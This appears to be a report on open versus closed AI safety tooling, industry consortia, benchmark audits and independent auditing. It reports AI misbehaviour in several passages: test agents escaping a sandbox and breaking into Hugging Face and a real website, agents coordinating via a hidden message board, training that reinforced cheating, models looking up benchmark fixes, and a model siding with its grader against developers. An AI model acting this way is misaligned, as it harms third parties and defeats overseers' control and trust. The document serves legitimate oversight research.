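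### Sharing among firms only

Some companies share safety work with one another but not with the public. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. Social platforms have similar arrangements, such as Lantern, a programme through which they pass each other signals about accounts that endanger children.

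Secrecy lets members of these exchanges describe an attack that works on several companies' models before anyone has a fix, and lets a platform warn others about a suspect without publishing an accusation. However, a small company outside the group may be exposed to the same attack without being warned. Researchers cannot check whether members share promptly or hold back embarrassing findings, and a person wrongly flagged by one platform may never learn why others have restricted their account.

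The Coalition for Secure AI is more open than the Forum. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and others launch AI cybersecurity consortium* (2024) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and NVIDIA among its founders. The coalition works under OASIS, a non-profit that oversees open-source projects, and began with three open workstreams: scanning AI systems for security risks, choosing which protections to invest in, and checking software and models from outside suppliers. Outsiders can use what it produces, but most of the people who decide what it works on come from companies.

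In a more direct exchange in the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and published their findings in August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved at least as well as its own models in most tests, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely to help with misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models declined up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own models answered more and made more mistakes.

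Outsiders could read those findings but could not repeat the exercise, because they lacked the relaxed safeguards and some of the tests. The Decoder reported at Petri's launch that Anthropic had used the tool in a collaboration with OpenAI, so at least some of what began as an exchange between two firms is now available to everyone.

Competition law permits most sharing of this kind. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union has a similar rule, with an exemption for agreements that benefit consumers and restrict competition no more than they need to. In 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, because such information is usually technical and unlike prices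 or business plans. Lists of jailbreaks and sets of test questions are the same kind of information.

An agreement to delay products or limit the size of training runs is much riskier legally, because it restricts what companies offer. Many of the pacts in the economic models above do this, so rivals who wanted to slow down together would probably need legislation or official approval. A members-only tool could also create legal problems if companies needed it to compete and the group kept rivals out, but publishing the tool removes that objection.

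### The Open Secure AI Alliance

NVIDIA launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July 2026 to develop open tools for securing AI systems, especially agents. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026), published that day, lists 37 inaugural partners, including the foundation itself and NVIDIA. By October, the list in NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety* had grown to about 120, among them Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Mistral, Mozilla and most of the large security companies.

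Some of the contributions are years older than the Alliance, so the list overstates how much the Alliance has produced. NVIDIA supplied NOOA, a new framework meant to make an agent's behaviour easier to test and trace. HPE works on SPIFFE and SPIRE, which let software prove its identity before it connects to other systems. Hugging Face's Safetensors is a file format that stores model weights without the risk that opening the file will run hidden code. IBM and Red Hat distribute signed security patches through Lightwell. NVIDIA also counts Microsoft's MDASH, in which several AI agents search for exploitable bugs and debate whether each bug is real, but in its announcement NVIDIA gives no licence for MDASH and does not claim that outsiders can inspect it.

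On 2 September the Linux Foundation announced that it had taken over the Alliance's governance, as THE Journal's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moving Under Linux Foundation* reports. The most ambitious plan so far is the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. Companies would report AI incidents and near misses in confidence, SAFE would warn anyone affected, and its analysts would turn recurring failures into tests and recommended settings that everyone can use. For instance, if several companies' test agents reached real systems by mistake, SAFE might recommend that test machines block all network connections by default. This could let outsiders learn from incidents without exposing the companies that report them. SAFE is still a proposal, and the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* invites comments on it.

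OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are not on the list of partners, so the Alliance lacks the companies with the most experience of defending the leading closed models. Their absence does not prove that they oppose shared security work. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped to found the Coalition for Secure AI, and Meta signed an open letter in favour of open-weight models the week before the launch.

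Many Alliance members would profit from wider use of open models. NVIDIA sells the chips that organisations need to run them, security companies can sell products and advice to customers who run AI on their own machines, and several members develop open-weight models themselves. The Alliance's backers also want policymakers to treat open models as defensive assets and avoid blanket restrictions on them. Laboratories outside the Alliance have the opposite interest because they sell access to closed models. Most of the evidence on both sides comes from companies with a commercial interest in the debate, though this doesn't make their arguments wrong.

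The Alliance also groups safety tools with powerful general models, although releasing the two carries different risks. NVIDIA and the Linux Foundation both cite the attack on Hugging Face in July, when closed models refused to help Hugging Face's investigators but an open model helped them. This is a good reason to give defenders a capable model they control, but it doesn't show that every frontier model should be open, because a closed provider could have given verified defenders special access.

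### Who gains and who loses

| | From closed tools | From shared tools |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier laboratories | They can keep a lead and hide their defences, but they pay for everything and outsiders have to trust them. | They get outside improvements and more credible results, but rivals and attackers get the tool too. |
| Small firms | They get a working service without specialist staff, but the supplier can raise the price or stop. | They pay no licence fee and keep their data, but someone has to install and maintain the tool. |
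| Independent researchers | They can test some products from outside, but the provider can watch them and end their access. | They can repeat and correct other people's work, but still cannot see private models or traffic. |
| Governments | They may get confidential access, but only while the company cooperates or the law compels it. | They can apply one test to many companies, but developers can prepare for it. |
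| The public | They are safer where a good private tool is in use, but cannot check its mistakes. | Smaller services can protect them too, but one flaw can affect many services. |

A free licence is often the smaller part of what a small firm saves. Bertucio de Hollembeak (quoted above as Bertucio) explains in *Releasing and consuming open source* that a platform hosting Coop or Osprey itself has to install updates and keep the data streams and databases running. An organisation that already runs similar systems may hardly notice the extra work, but for others it is entirely new. They can pay a vendor to run the tool, as customers of the company Musubi do with Coop. A customer unhappy with the vendor can take the open version elsewhere, which Smyte's customers could not do.

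The tools are also harder to use than their supporters sometimes suggest. Smith writes that safety teams can deploy new Osprey rules without depending on engineers. But when ROOST watched analysts at Discord and Bluesky, a social network, it found that they had to submit each rule as a change to the code, which slowed down non-programmers. ROOST planned to let them edit rules on screen instead. Users had also told ROOST that Coop was complicated to install, a problem inherited from the commercial product, and ROOST made simpler installation a goal for version 1.0. It has since announced that release in *Coop 1.0*.

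Even so, some very small groups have managed to use shared tools. Skywatch, a volunteer-style project, labels accounts and posts on Bluesky's network so that users can decide what to see. It runs partly on Osprey, as ROOST reported from a conference in 2026. Such a project could hardly pay commercial prices, and often could not find out what they are. Of the six commercial red-teaming platforms that Agent Security Index compares, only Enkrypt AI publishes its prices, which are $149 and $1,499 a month for its two standard paid plans.

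Large platforms may gain from the protection of small ones. Smith argues that abusers use poorly defended services to develop threats that later reach bigger platforms. If he is right, Discord's own users face fewer attacks when smaller platforms use Osprey, and free riding is less of an obstacle to sharing tools than the simplest economic theory suggests. He offers no data on how often abuse spreads this way.

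Proprietary and shared tools both serve many people outside North America poorly. ROOST observes that designers often assume that users are American, speak English and have fast internet connections, although much front-line moderation takes place elsewhere. An open tool at least lets a team in Jakarta or Nairobi add its own language and rules, but a free licence does not provide the money and time the team needs to do so.

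### Do closed laboratories take more than they give?

Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026) object in *Position* that community work on AI often enriches companies whose commitment to openness is weak. Volunteers write tests, tools and datasets that they believe will benefit everyone, and laboratories then use this work to improve closed models. The laboratories also collect their users' questions, corrections and preferences, and rarely share this data. The paper's main example is open-source programmers who work with closed coding agents. When these programmers correct an agent's mistakes, they show its maker how skilled people solve problems.

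Copying a tool does not in itself take it away from anyone. A laboratory that uses garak to harden a closed model makes its customers safer and leaves garak as useful to everyone else as before. The community loses something when its contributors move to private projects, when a company gains control over a tool's direction, or when volunteers stop contributing because they feel exploited. OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo moved a team and a project under a laboratory's control, though the code has stayed open.

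Laboratories can answer that they release tools too, which is partly true. Anthropic gave away Petri and its circuit-tracing library, and OpenAI published gpt-oss-safeguard and the teen-safety policies. This help matters because, according to Tan and colleagues, safety work needs steady investment that volunteers and underfunded groups cannot reliably provide, and open models are often less safe than closed ones as a result.

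But companies choose what to release. Bertucio de Hollembeak lists several motives for releasing a tool, including earning trust, setting a common standard, and sharing something useful that does not set the company's product apart. Tools that do set a product apart tend to stay private. OpenAI has kept both Safety Reasoner and GPT-Red, a model that attacks the company's other models so that engineers can harden them against prompt injection. According to *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* (Constantin, 2026), GPT-Red works too well to release. That may well be a sound reason, since an automated attacker is more dangerous than a classifier if misused. Keeping GPT-Red private also means that developers who use OpenAI's free tools test their products with weaker attacks than OpenAI uses on its own.

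One fair test of a release is whether the company itself relies on the same version. By Discord's account, Osprey passes completely. Petri passes in part, because it is one element of Anthropic's assessments. Gpt-oss-safeguard does less well, since OpenAI uses its private Safety Reasoner instead. Tan and colleagues' objection is therefore too broad if it covers every company that releases safety tools. But it does describe a real imbalance at the frontier, where laboratories can use everything the community publishes and release only the parts of their own work that they can spare.

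### What adoption figures can and cannot prove

GitHub stars and downloads are easy to count but give little evidence of how much a tool is used. A star takes one click, and a download may come from a student or from an automated system that fetches the same file every night. By November 2026 nearly 27,000 GitHub users had starred Promptfoo, compared with about 10,000 for garak, 4,800 for PyRIT and 3,200 for Inspect. Coop had far fewer stars in June, yet ROOST says Notion, Kyodo and Musubi use it on live services.

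Claims about corporate users are not much more reliable. OpenAI said that more than 25% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, trusted Promptfoo's tools, which would be more than 125 companies. The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies* put the number at more than 30 and also reported 125,000 developers. Perhaps the larger company figure includes companies where a single employee has tried the free version and the smaller one counts only paying customers, but neither source explains its method.

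Osprey has the best evidence of use in production. In a talk at the developers' conference FOSDEM in early 2026, ROOST said Bluesky was using Osprey to process over 45 million events a day, and the first automated rules were producing more than 100,000 enforcement actions a day. Matrix.org, which supports a decentralised messaging network, was also adopting it.

Smith also writes that more than 360 million users belong to an ecosystem where open safety tools are in use. The total presumably includes Discord's own users, whom Osprey already protected before its release. Coop's users likewise include Notion, which was already a customer of Cove. Measuring what sharing added would require counting the services that previously had no comparable tool and finding out what changed for them.

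A platform that takes 100,000 enforcement actions a day could be preventing a lot of harm or making a lot of mistakes. Reviewers could estimate the error rate by checking a random sample. If 20 of 1,000 sampled actions were wrong, the error rate would be about 2%, or roughly 2,000 wrongful actions a day. ROOST plans to add a "shadow mode" to Osprey that runs a new rule without acting on the results, which would let a platform make this check before the rule affects users.

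Missed harm is much harder to measure. Suppose one in 10,000 of the events that Osprey lets through is harmful. Bluesky would then miss about 4,500 harmful events a day, but a random sample of 1,000 would probably contain none. Reviewers would have to examine around 30,000 to find three. Platforms that adopt a safety tool also tend to have staff who care about safety, so the staff may explain a lower rate of harm more than the tool does.

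Reports of child abuse material could help separate a tool's effect from that of the staff who use it. In 2024, more than 8% of the technology industry's reports to NCMEC contained too little information for its staff to tell where the offence had happened or which police force should receive the report. ROOST has worked with NCMEC to design Coop's forms to ask for the missing details. NCMEC could measure how the share of unusable reports changed at platforms that adopted Coop and compare this with the share at platforms that did not.

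## What audits of shared and closed tools have found

Learning whether a tool works requires examining it, because adoption figures only count its users. How much an outside auditor can examine depends on what the maker has released.

### What an outsider can check

| Part of the tool | Everything published | Only the weights published | Hosted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Read it, run it and look for bugs | Read the code that runs the model, but often not the code that trained it | Nothing |
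| Weights | Run, measure and retrain a fixed copy | The same | Send inputs and count the errors |
| Training data | Search it for wrong labels and gaps | Guess at gaps from the errors | Guess at gaps from the errors |
| Policy text | Compare it with what the tool flags | The same, if the maker publishes it | Read the public version, which may leave out internal rules |
| Thresholds | Test every setting | Test every setting | Often see only the verdict |
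| Test items | Check each answer | Nothing, unless the maker publishes them separately | The same |
| Scoring code | Rerun it on the same outputs | Nothing, unless the maker publishes it separately | Take the score on trust |
| Isolation of test machines | Check the design and attack one's own copy | The same, if the maker publishes the design | Nothing without an invitation |

EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models, and OpenMined, which builds privacy software, demonstrated how outsiders can query a private training dataset without seeing it. An auditor might use such a method to find out how many of a classifier's training examples are in a particular dialect. The owner would still have to permit the queries.

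A sandbox's isolation is difficult to audit even when its code is open. The code shows how the sandbox should seal off a test machine, but the people who set up the machine can leave a network connection open by mistake. Only someone with access to the machine or its network records can detect the mistake.

### Auditing a shared tool step by step

The cheapest check is for other developers to read each change before the maintainers accept it. Rao's *Building Safety Infrastructure in the Open* describes how ROOST does this. Its code and proposed changes are public, and developers discuss them on a chat server and at office hours. The reviewers either volunteer or are paid by their employers. Rao doesn't say how many faults they have caught. He also warns that each new subsystem makes the software harder to understand, test and debug, which presumably makes it harder for outsiders to review.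 Khan mentions log4j, a widely used logging component that had a serious vulnerability, as a case where a few developers carried far too much of the responsibility.

A project can also commission a security audit. Specialists agree on a scope, spend some weeks reading and attacking the code, and report privately so that the maintainers can fix any faults before they become public. The project's sponsor usually pays. The scope matters because an audit of a classifier's code could find that a malformed file crashes the program but miss that the model fails to flag threats written in Tamil.

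OpenSSF Scorecard, free software from the Open Source Security Foundation, automates part of the work. It examines a project's public repository and scores it out of ten on practices such as reviewing changes, fixing known vulnerabilities and signing releases. The foundation and its contributors bear the cost of developing it, and running it costs almost nothing. A high score is evidence of careful habits, but it doesn't show that the reviewers understood what they approved, and Scorecard doesn't measure a classifier's false positive rate.

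Users also need to know that the program they download is the one that people reviewed. A developer can sign a release with a secret key, which lets users confirm that it came from the key's holder and wasn't altered on the way. This fails if the key's holder is dishonest, as with XZ Utils, a compression library whose attacker had become one of its maintainers. A reproducible build adds another check, because independent people can compile the published code and compare the result, bit by bit, with the official program. The main burden for maintainers is the work of removing every accidental difference between builds.

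Auditors can rarely check model weights by reproducing them, because that would require the original training data, a lot of computing power and exactly the same random choices during training. Auditors can confirm that two copies of the weights are identical, but not that the maker trained them on the data it describes.

Anyone who wants to rely on published results can also rerun them, normally at their own expense. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research non-profit, did this for SWE-bench Pro, a test of programming ability. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that CAIS staff reproduced OpenAI's published figures for GPT-5.4 using Harbor, an open framework for running such tests. As outside users of this shared tool, they also found a few faults in it and contributed fixes. The two teams got the same score from the same test, but the test itself could still be wrong.

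Answering bug reports takes the maker's time, and some reports go unanswered. In *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a user describes auditing all of SWE-bench Pro and finding that models could not fairly solve 15% to 24% of the tasks. Some tests, for example, required the exact class names the original programmers had chosen. The user reported the problem to the project and got no reply.

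### Errors in three widely used test sets

OpenAI audited the coding test SWE-bench Verified and later a newer one, SWE-bench Pro. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has audited its own mathematics test, FrontierMath. All three tests measure ability, but their errors can also affect safety decisions. OpenAI uses coding results when it applies its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for models that may have dangerous capabilities. A test that marks correct work as wrong makes a model look less capable, and perhaps less dangerous, than it is.

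| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor and date | OpenAI, February 2026 | OpenAI, July 2026 | Epoch AI, June 2026 |
| Who can read the items | Anyone | Anyone, for 731 of 1,865 tasks | Anyone for 12 problems, OpenAI for most |
| What the auditor examined | 138 of 500 problems, chosen because a model often failed them | The 731 public tasks, with a deeper look at 286 | The full set of 350 problems |
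| Share faulty | 59.4% of the 138 | 27.4% or 34.1% of the 731 | 42% of the 350 |

The 59.4% figure is the error rate for the audited problems only, not the whole set. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the auditors took problems that the company's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported. They found about 82 faulty problems. Even if the other 362 problems were all sound, the error rate for the whole set would be 16%.

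OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to exclude faulty problems. Three experts reviewed each candidate, but an audit still found faults. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the instructions didn't mention. One required a function called `get_annotation`, so a program that did the same job with a differently named function failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for work that the instructions didn't ask for. One problem described a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests covered three bugs.

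OpenAI used AI to do more of the searching when it audited SWE-bench Pro, which another company had built. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automated filter that read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task by running the code, and a researcher who read their reports judged 200 of the tasks broken. Separately, five engineers looked at each of the 286 and counted 249 as broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken and withdrew its earlier advice to use the benchmark.

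The best score on those 731 tasks had reached 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, solving every sound task would earn only 70%, so the best model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks have weak tests that accept incomplete work, and a model may also have seen the answer before.

OpenAI found strong evidence that models had memorized parts of SWE-bench Verified. It had GPT-5 spend up to 15 turns prompting three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for memorized details of each problem. All three could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for at least some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's ID.

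Models can also find answers during the test. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' stored history. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor, describes an experiment by Cursor, which sells a coding assistant. Cursor concluded that Claude Opus 4.8 had looked up the fix in the history or on the web in 63% of its successes. After Cursor sealed the history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

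Looked-up fixes made up about 55 points of the original score, but the score fell by only 14 points, so the model could apparently solve most of those tasks by itself. Cursor has a competing model, so an independent repeat of the experiment would be useful. The test environment was poorly isolated, and readers who checked only the questions and answers would have missed this.

FrontierMath has much better protection against this kind of leak, but it had the highest error rate of the three. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, all of which expert mathematicians had written and vetted. Early human reviews had suggested that only about one problem in 20 needed correcting, according to *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by the consultancy Digital Applied. In May 2026, a notice in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an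 AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human review, the share was 42%.

Models scored higher on the corrected set, although Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that their ranking stayed much the same. Digital Applied puts GPT-5.5's score on the hardest tier at about 35% before the correction and 72.5% after it. Epoch corrected 12 of that tier's 50 problems and removed seven. Those changes could account for nearly all of the rise only if the model had solved all 12 corrected problems, so some other difference between the two runs probably contributed. A test with many errors can still rank models roughly correctly while badly misstating how capable they are, which is a problem for a regulator who sets a limit at a fixed score.

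### Did public use expose the faults?

These audits give only modest support to the claim that secrecy leads to more errors. The private set had the highest error rate, as supporters of openness would predict. But research mathematics is harder to check than a software repair, and the auditors used different definitions of a fault, so the comparison can't separate the effect of secrecy from the effects of these differences.

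SWE-bench Verified was public for about 18 months before OpenAI published its audit. Users may well have noticed individual faults in that time, but the overall count came from an organised review by the benchmark's own maker, as it did for FrontierMath. SWE-bench Pro is the best evidence for openness, because the LessWrong user and OpenAI could both audit it even though neither had made it. Their results, 15–24% and about 30%, agree fairly well given how much their methods differed.

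Outsiders cannot check the rest of SWE-bench Pro this way. Verdent's *What is SWE-bench Pro* lists 858 held-out tasks and 276 private ones, which leaves only 39% of the benchmark public. The hidden tasks may well contain similar faults if the same methods produced them. Some outside parties may also have access to a benchmark that is closed to the public. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* discloses that OpenAI paid for 300 of the questions, owns them, and can see the problems and solutions for all but 50.

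AI assistance may strengthen the case for openness over time. It helped auditors find faults in both a public set and a private one, and OpenAI says that such checks were costly or impractical until recently. As they get cheaper, more outsiders will be able to audit any set they can read, but only the owner of a private set and the people it admits will be able to audit that set.

### Safety test sets are harder to audit

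Experts can usually agree on the answer to a mathematics problem, but whether a joke about a king is harmful depends on the policy and often on the country, as the disagreements over Thailand's royal family in the Southeast Asian test showed. Auditors of safety datasets therefore have to separate clear mistakes from disputed judgements. If five reviewers apply the same written policy and split three to two, the item may be unsuitable for scoring even if its label is defensible.

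The classifier tests described earlier found faults in safety datasets, such as doubtful labels and requests that favoured one company's model. The tests were not designed to measure an error rate, so they don't show how common such faults are.

An audit like OpenAI's could start with the items on which several good classifiers disagree with the official label. This finds mistakes efficiently but overstates the overall error rate, so the auditors should also check a random sample. If 40 of 400 random items had wrong labels, the rate for the whole set would probably be between 7% and 13%. Correct labels alone don't make a good test, so the auditors would also need to check for duplicated items, leaked items and harmful categories with too few examples.

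### Confidential review

A company can give an auditor access to its closed tool under contract, but each has something to keep from the other. If the auditor sends test questions to a model the company hosts, the company sees them and could train on them. If the company hands over the weights, it risks losing its most valuable property.

In August 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) announced a "double-blind" evaluation that avoids both. Its partners included Singapore's AI Safety Institute, OpenMined, the testing consortium MLCommons, and AVERI, a non-profit that promotes outside audits of AI companies. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* notes that the questions came from sets that MLCommons and the Singapore institute had held in reserve. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) explains how AVERI's test worked:

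1. Google and AVERI each submitted code for an enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read.
2. Each side had to approve the other's code. Where a company wanted to hide a section, software restricted that section to a list of permitted operations, none of which could send data out.
3. The hardware produced an attestation, a signed report that identified the code inside the enclave.
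4. The encrypted questions and weights went in, and the model answered.
5. AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers, then gave Google a confidential report.

The partners did not fully achieve this design. Google's model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, used proprietary code that AVERI could not completely inspect, and AVERI accepted this. Outsiders cannot reproduce the builds of the operating system inside the enclave. Google's services also sign and verify the attestation, so an auditor who suspected Google of cheating would still have to trust it for those steps. The public learned how the method works but not how the model scored.

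The test was still a large advance on a 2024 trial, in which OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute used the old GPT-2 model and five sample questions. The encryption adds less than 5% to the computing work, according to an NVIDIA estimate the partners cited. Most of the expense is for lawyers and code reviewers. Flash-Lite is small enough to run on one processor, and the partners have not yet tried the method on a model that needs many. Private safety classifiers are usually small too, so OpenAI could probably submit Safety Reasoner to a similar test without publishing its weights.

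Other researchers have proposed similar designs. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built a prototype that runs safety tests inside an enclave and lets users verify that they are dealing with the model that passed. *Auditor in a box* proposes using an open language model as the auditor, running it in an enclave to check a laboratory's internal practices repeatedly. Both sides can inspect the auditing model beforehand, which makes this a good use for an open tool inside a closed company. They would have to make sure that nobody can get a favourable verdict from the model through carefully worded input.

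### Who pays, and who sets the scope

AVERI took no payment for the Gemini test. It refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives, though it accepts free use of models from several of these companies. Miles Brundage, who leads it, has suggested that companies could pay into a common fund, or pay for an audit without choosing the auditor. He cites financial auditing as a warning of what can happen when auditors come to depend on the companies they examine. Anderson has similar doubts about evaluators paid by the vendor.

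Auditors can depend on AI companies for more than money. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, objects that outside auditors need data and computing power that the companies control. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, also works through voluntary agreements. An auditor who publishes an unwelcome finding could lose access to the next model.

METR's investigation at OpenAI shows how much an invited team can find and how a company can limit what it examines. In July 2026, during a test, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open models. Ryan Greenblatt, Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk then spent six days on OpenAI's premises and used roughly 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct a message board through which the agents had communicated. Someone who could only query the finished model would never have seen it. But the scope agreed with OpenAI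 excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training. OpenAI covered that subject in its own report, where it admitted that training had reinforced complex cheating.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues that outsiders should examine training runs as well as finished models. It proposes three degrees of access: to versions of the model saved during training, to the training data and tasks, and to records of how the company responded to warning signs. In one scenario, Apollo found that an early version of an OpenAI model sided with the grader against its developers 40% of the time, while a late version did so 87% of the time. Apollo hopes to do such assessments itself, so it stands to benefit if the idea is adopted, but the result shows that the choice of version can change what an auditor finds.

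Anthropic's review of its own process is another reason to allow outside audits. The company screens training environments before use and monitors them afterwards. It has acknowledged that these checks did not catch every problematic environment in time, and that it has not measured how well the screening works. An outside team could measure this by planting known faults among the environments and counting how many the screening finds.

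In September 2026 Anthropic committed to hosting evaluators inside the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*. The Straits Times' *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust* reported on the essay in which Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower development of AI capabilities. Evaluators who stay for months can watch a classifier's thresholds change and see which warnings engineers ignore. Their value to the public will depend on whether they can choose what to examine and publish their findings without the company's approval.

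### The audits Illinois will require

From 1 January 2028, an Illinois law, SB 315, will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission an independent compliance audit every year and publish a summary. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. Companies that have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already have to give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time.

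Under the Illinois law, the company hires the auditor, the arrangement that worries Brundage. A compliance audit is also narrower than the classifier tests were. Auditors can confirm that a company ran its weapons filter on all the traffic it promised to cover without measuring how many dangerous requests got past. Even if the auditors had that number, a summary might omit it. The law could still help, because a company that must admit auditors every year has a reason to keep records they can check. Carly Tryens of AVERI urges policymakers to demand deep, secure access for auditors, since rules of this kind give little guidance on how to get it.

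### Which system did the auditor inspect?

If an evaluator tests a hosted model with Inspect or Petri and publishes all the testing code and results, readers can check the code but can't tell whether the company served the evaluator the same model it serves the public. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, who has advised SpaceXAI on publishing the code that recommends posts on X, describes this gap in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* (2026). Tang points out that "Model 4.5" today and "Model 4.5" tomorrow may be different models, and that outsiders can't confirm that a published transcript is complete.

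Tang proposes that a company first put a hash in the name of each model it deploys. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file. Changing a single parameter would change the hash, but nobody could work out the weights from it. The company would run the model so that the same input always gives the same output, which would let people repeat a test and compare the results. It would then run its safety tests inside an enclave and record complete transcripts. Finally, it would deposit an identical copy of the model with a third party and commit in advance to a date or condition for releasing it. One possible condition is that public models exceed the deposited model on every risk the company tracks. After the release, anyone could check the old transcripts against the model.

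Software companies already do something like this, but Tang overstates their progress by calling reproducible builds the norm for proprietary operating systems. The system inside Google's enclave is a counterexample.

Until the release date, a hash published by the company proves little on its own, because the company could publish the hash of one model and run another. Outsiders would also need the attestation, or a mathematical proof that a particular model produced a particular answer. The hash would have to cover the hidden instructions, classifiers and thresholds that a hosted product usually includes, as well as the model, because the company can make the product much less safe by changing a threshold while the weights stay the same. The record would also have to include every run of a test, because complete transcripts of one run wouldn't reveal that the company had run the test ten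 times and reported the best result.

Users of a shared classifier can more easily check that they have the audited version. They can compare the hash of their copy with the hash of the copy an auditor tested, and they can keep using that copy. If a platform runs the classifier on its own servers, though, members of the public are in the position Tang describes and have to trust that the platform is running the audited version at the setting it claims.

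### When openness yields an audit

Outsiders could audit SWE-bench Pro because it was open, but the audit took a lot of work. Five engineers reviewed each of 286 tasks, for a total of 1,430 reviews. If each review took an hour, that would be about nine months of full-time work for one person. OpenAI had the staff and a reason to spend the money, because it used the scores in its own decisions. A shared classifier that serves a few hundred hobby forums may have no user in that position, even if many people download it.

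An open tool is therefore most likely to be audited when at least one large user depends on it and would be harmed by its errors. The audit helps only if the maintainers are willing to act on it. Epoch AI corrected its problems and published a list of the changes, while the LessWrong user's report went unanswered. If a tool has no large user, a sponsor could pay for a yearly audit and publish any faults left unrepaired. Brundage's idea of a common fund would suit this well, since firms would otherwise benefit from the audits without paying for them.

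The owner of a closed tool can commission an audit as thorough as any audit of an open one, and Epoch's work on FrontierMath suggests that owners who care about accuracy will sometimes do this without being asked. But METR's team could examine only what its agreement with OpenAI allowed. If the auditors of an open tool leave something out, another team can examine it without asking permission.

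## Failures of closed tools and suppliers

### The arithmetic of a shared supplier

A fault that auditors miss does more damage when several companies use the same supplier. Suppose four laboratories each pay an outside firm to run their most dangerous tests, and any such firm has a 1% chance of a serious failure in a given year.

| | Four independent suppliers | One common supplier |
|---|---|---|
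| Chance that at least one laboratory is affected | 3.9% | 1% |
| Chance that all four are affected | 1 in 100 million | 1% |
| Expected number of laboratories affected | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The industry has nearly four times as many bad years when laboratories use separate suppliers as when they share one, but almost every one of those years affects only one laboratory. A bad year with a shared supplier affects all of them at once.

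Simultaneous failures can do more harm than separate ones. If one of four laboratories runs unsound tests, regulators still have good results from the other three, but a supplier shared by all four can spoil every laboratory's results at once. If a joint failure does twice as much harm as four separate failures, the shared supplier would need a failure rate of about 0.5% to be as good a choice as four separate suppliers with failure rates of 1% each.

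A supplier that serves several laboratories might catch more faults than one that serves a single laboratory, because it can afford more specialists and sees more tests. The extra tests help only if someone reads the records. If a fault occurs in one run out of 10,000, a supplier that performs 10,000 runs for one laboratory has a 63% chance of encountering it. A supplier that performs 40,000 runs for four laboratories has a 98% chance, and one repair then protects all four.

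Separate suppliers may also be less independent than assumed in the table. If half of each supplier's 1% risk comes from a bad practice shared across the industry, the chance that all four fail in the same year is about 0.5%, compared with one in 100 million if their failures were independent. Hiring four firms instead of one would then only halve the risk that every supplier fails.

### One open connection, four laboratories

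Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google have all used Irregular, a Tel Aviv security firm with a few dozen employees, to test how well their models can break into computer systems. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) explains that laboratories switch off a model's safeguards for such tests to measure what it can do without them. The model gets a fictional target and has to find a piece of information hidden on a simulated network.

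Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes the scenario that caused much of the trouble. The scenario tested whether a model could help a malicious employee of a medium-sized company get at sensitive data. Irregular's engineers invented a name for the company, and their initial review missed a little-known website whose domain matched that name. The machines running the test were also connected to the internet by mistake. Most runs stayed inside the simulation, but in a handful a model went to the real website and broke in.

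The mistake came to light when OpenAI's disclosure of a different incident prompted Anthropic to search its own records. OpenAI said on 21 July 2026 that its models had carried out the attack on Hugging Face after escaping from one of its own test environments. Irregular had no part in that incident, although some press reports merge the two.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
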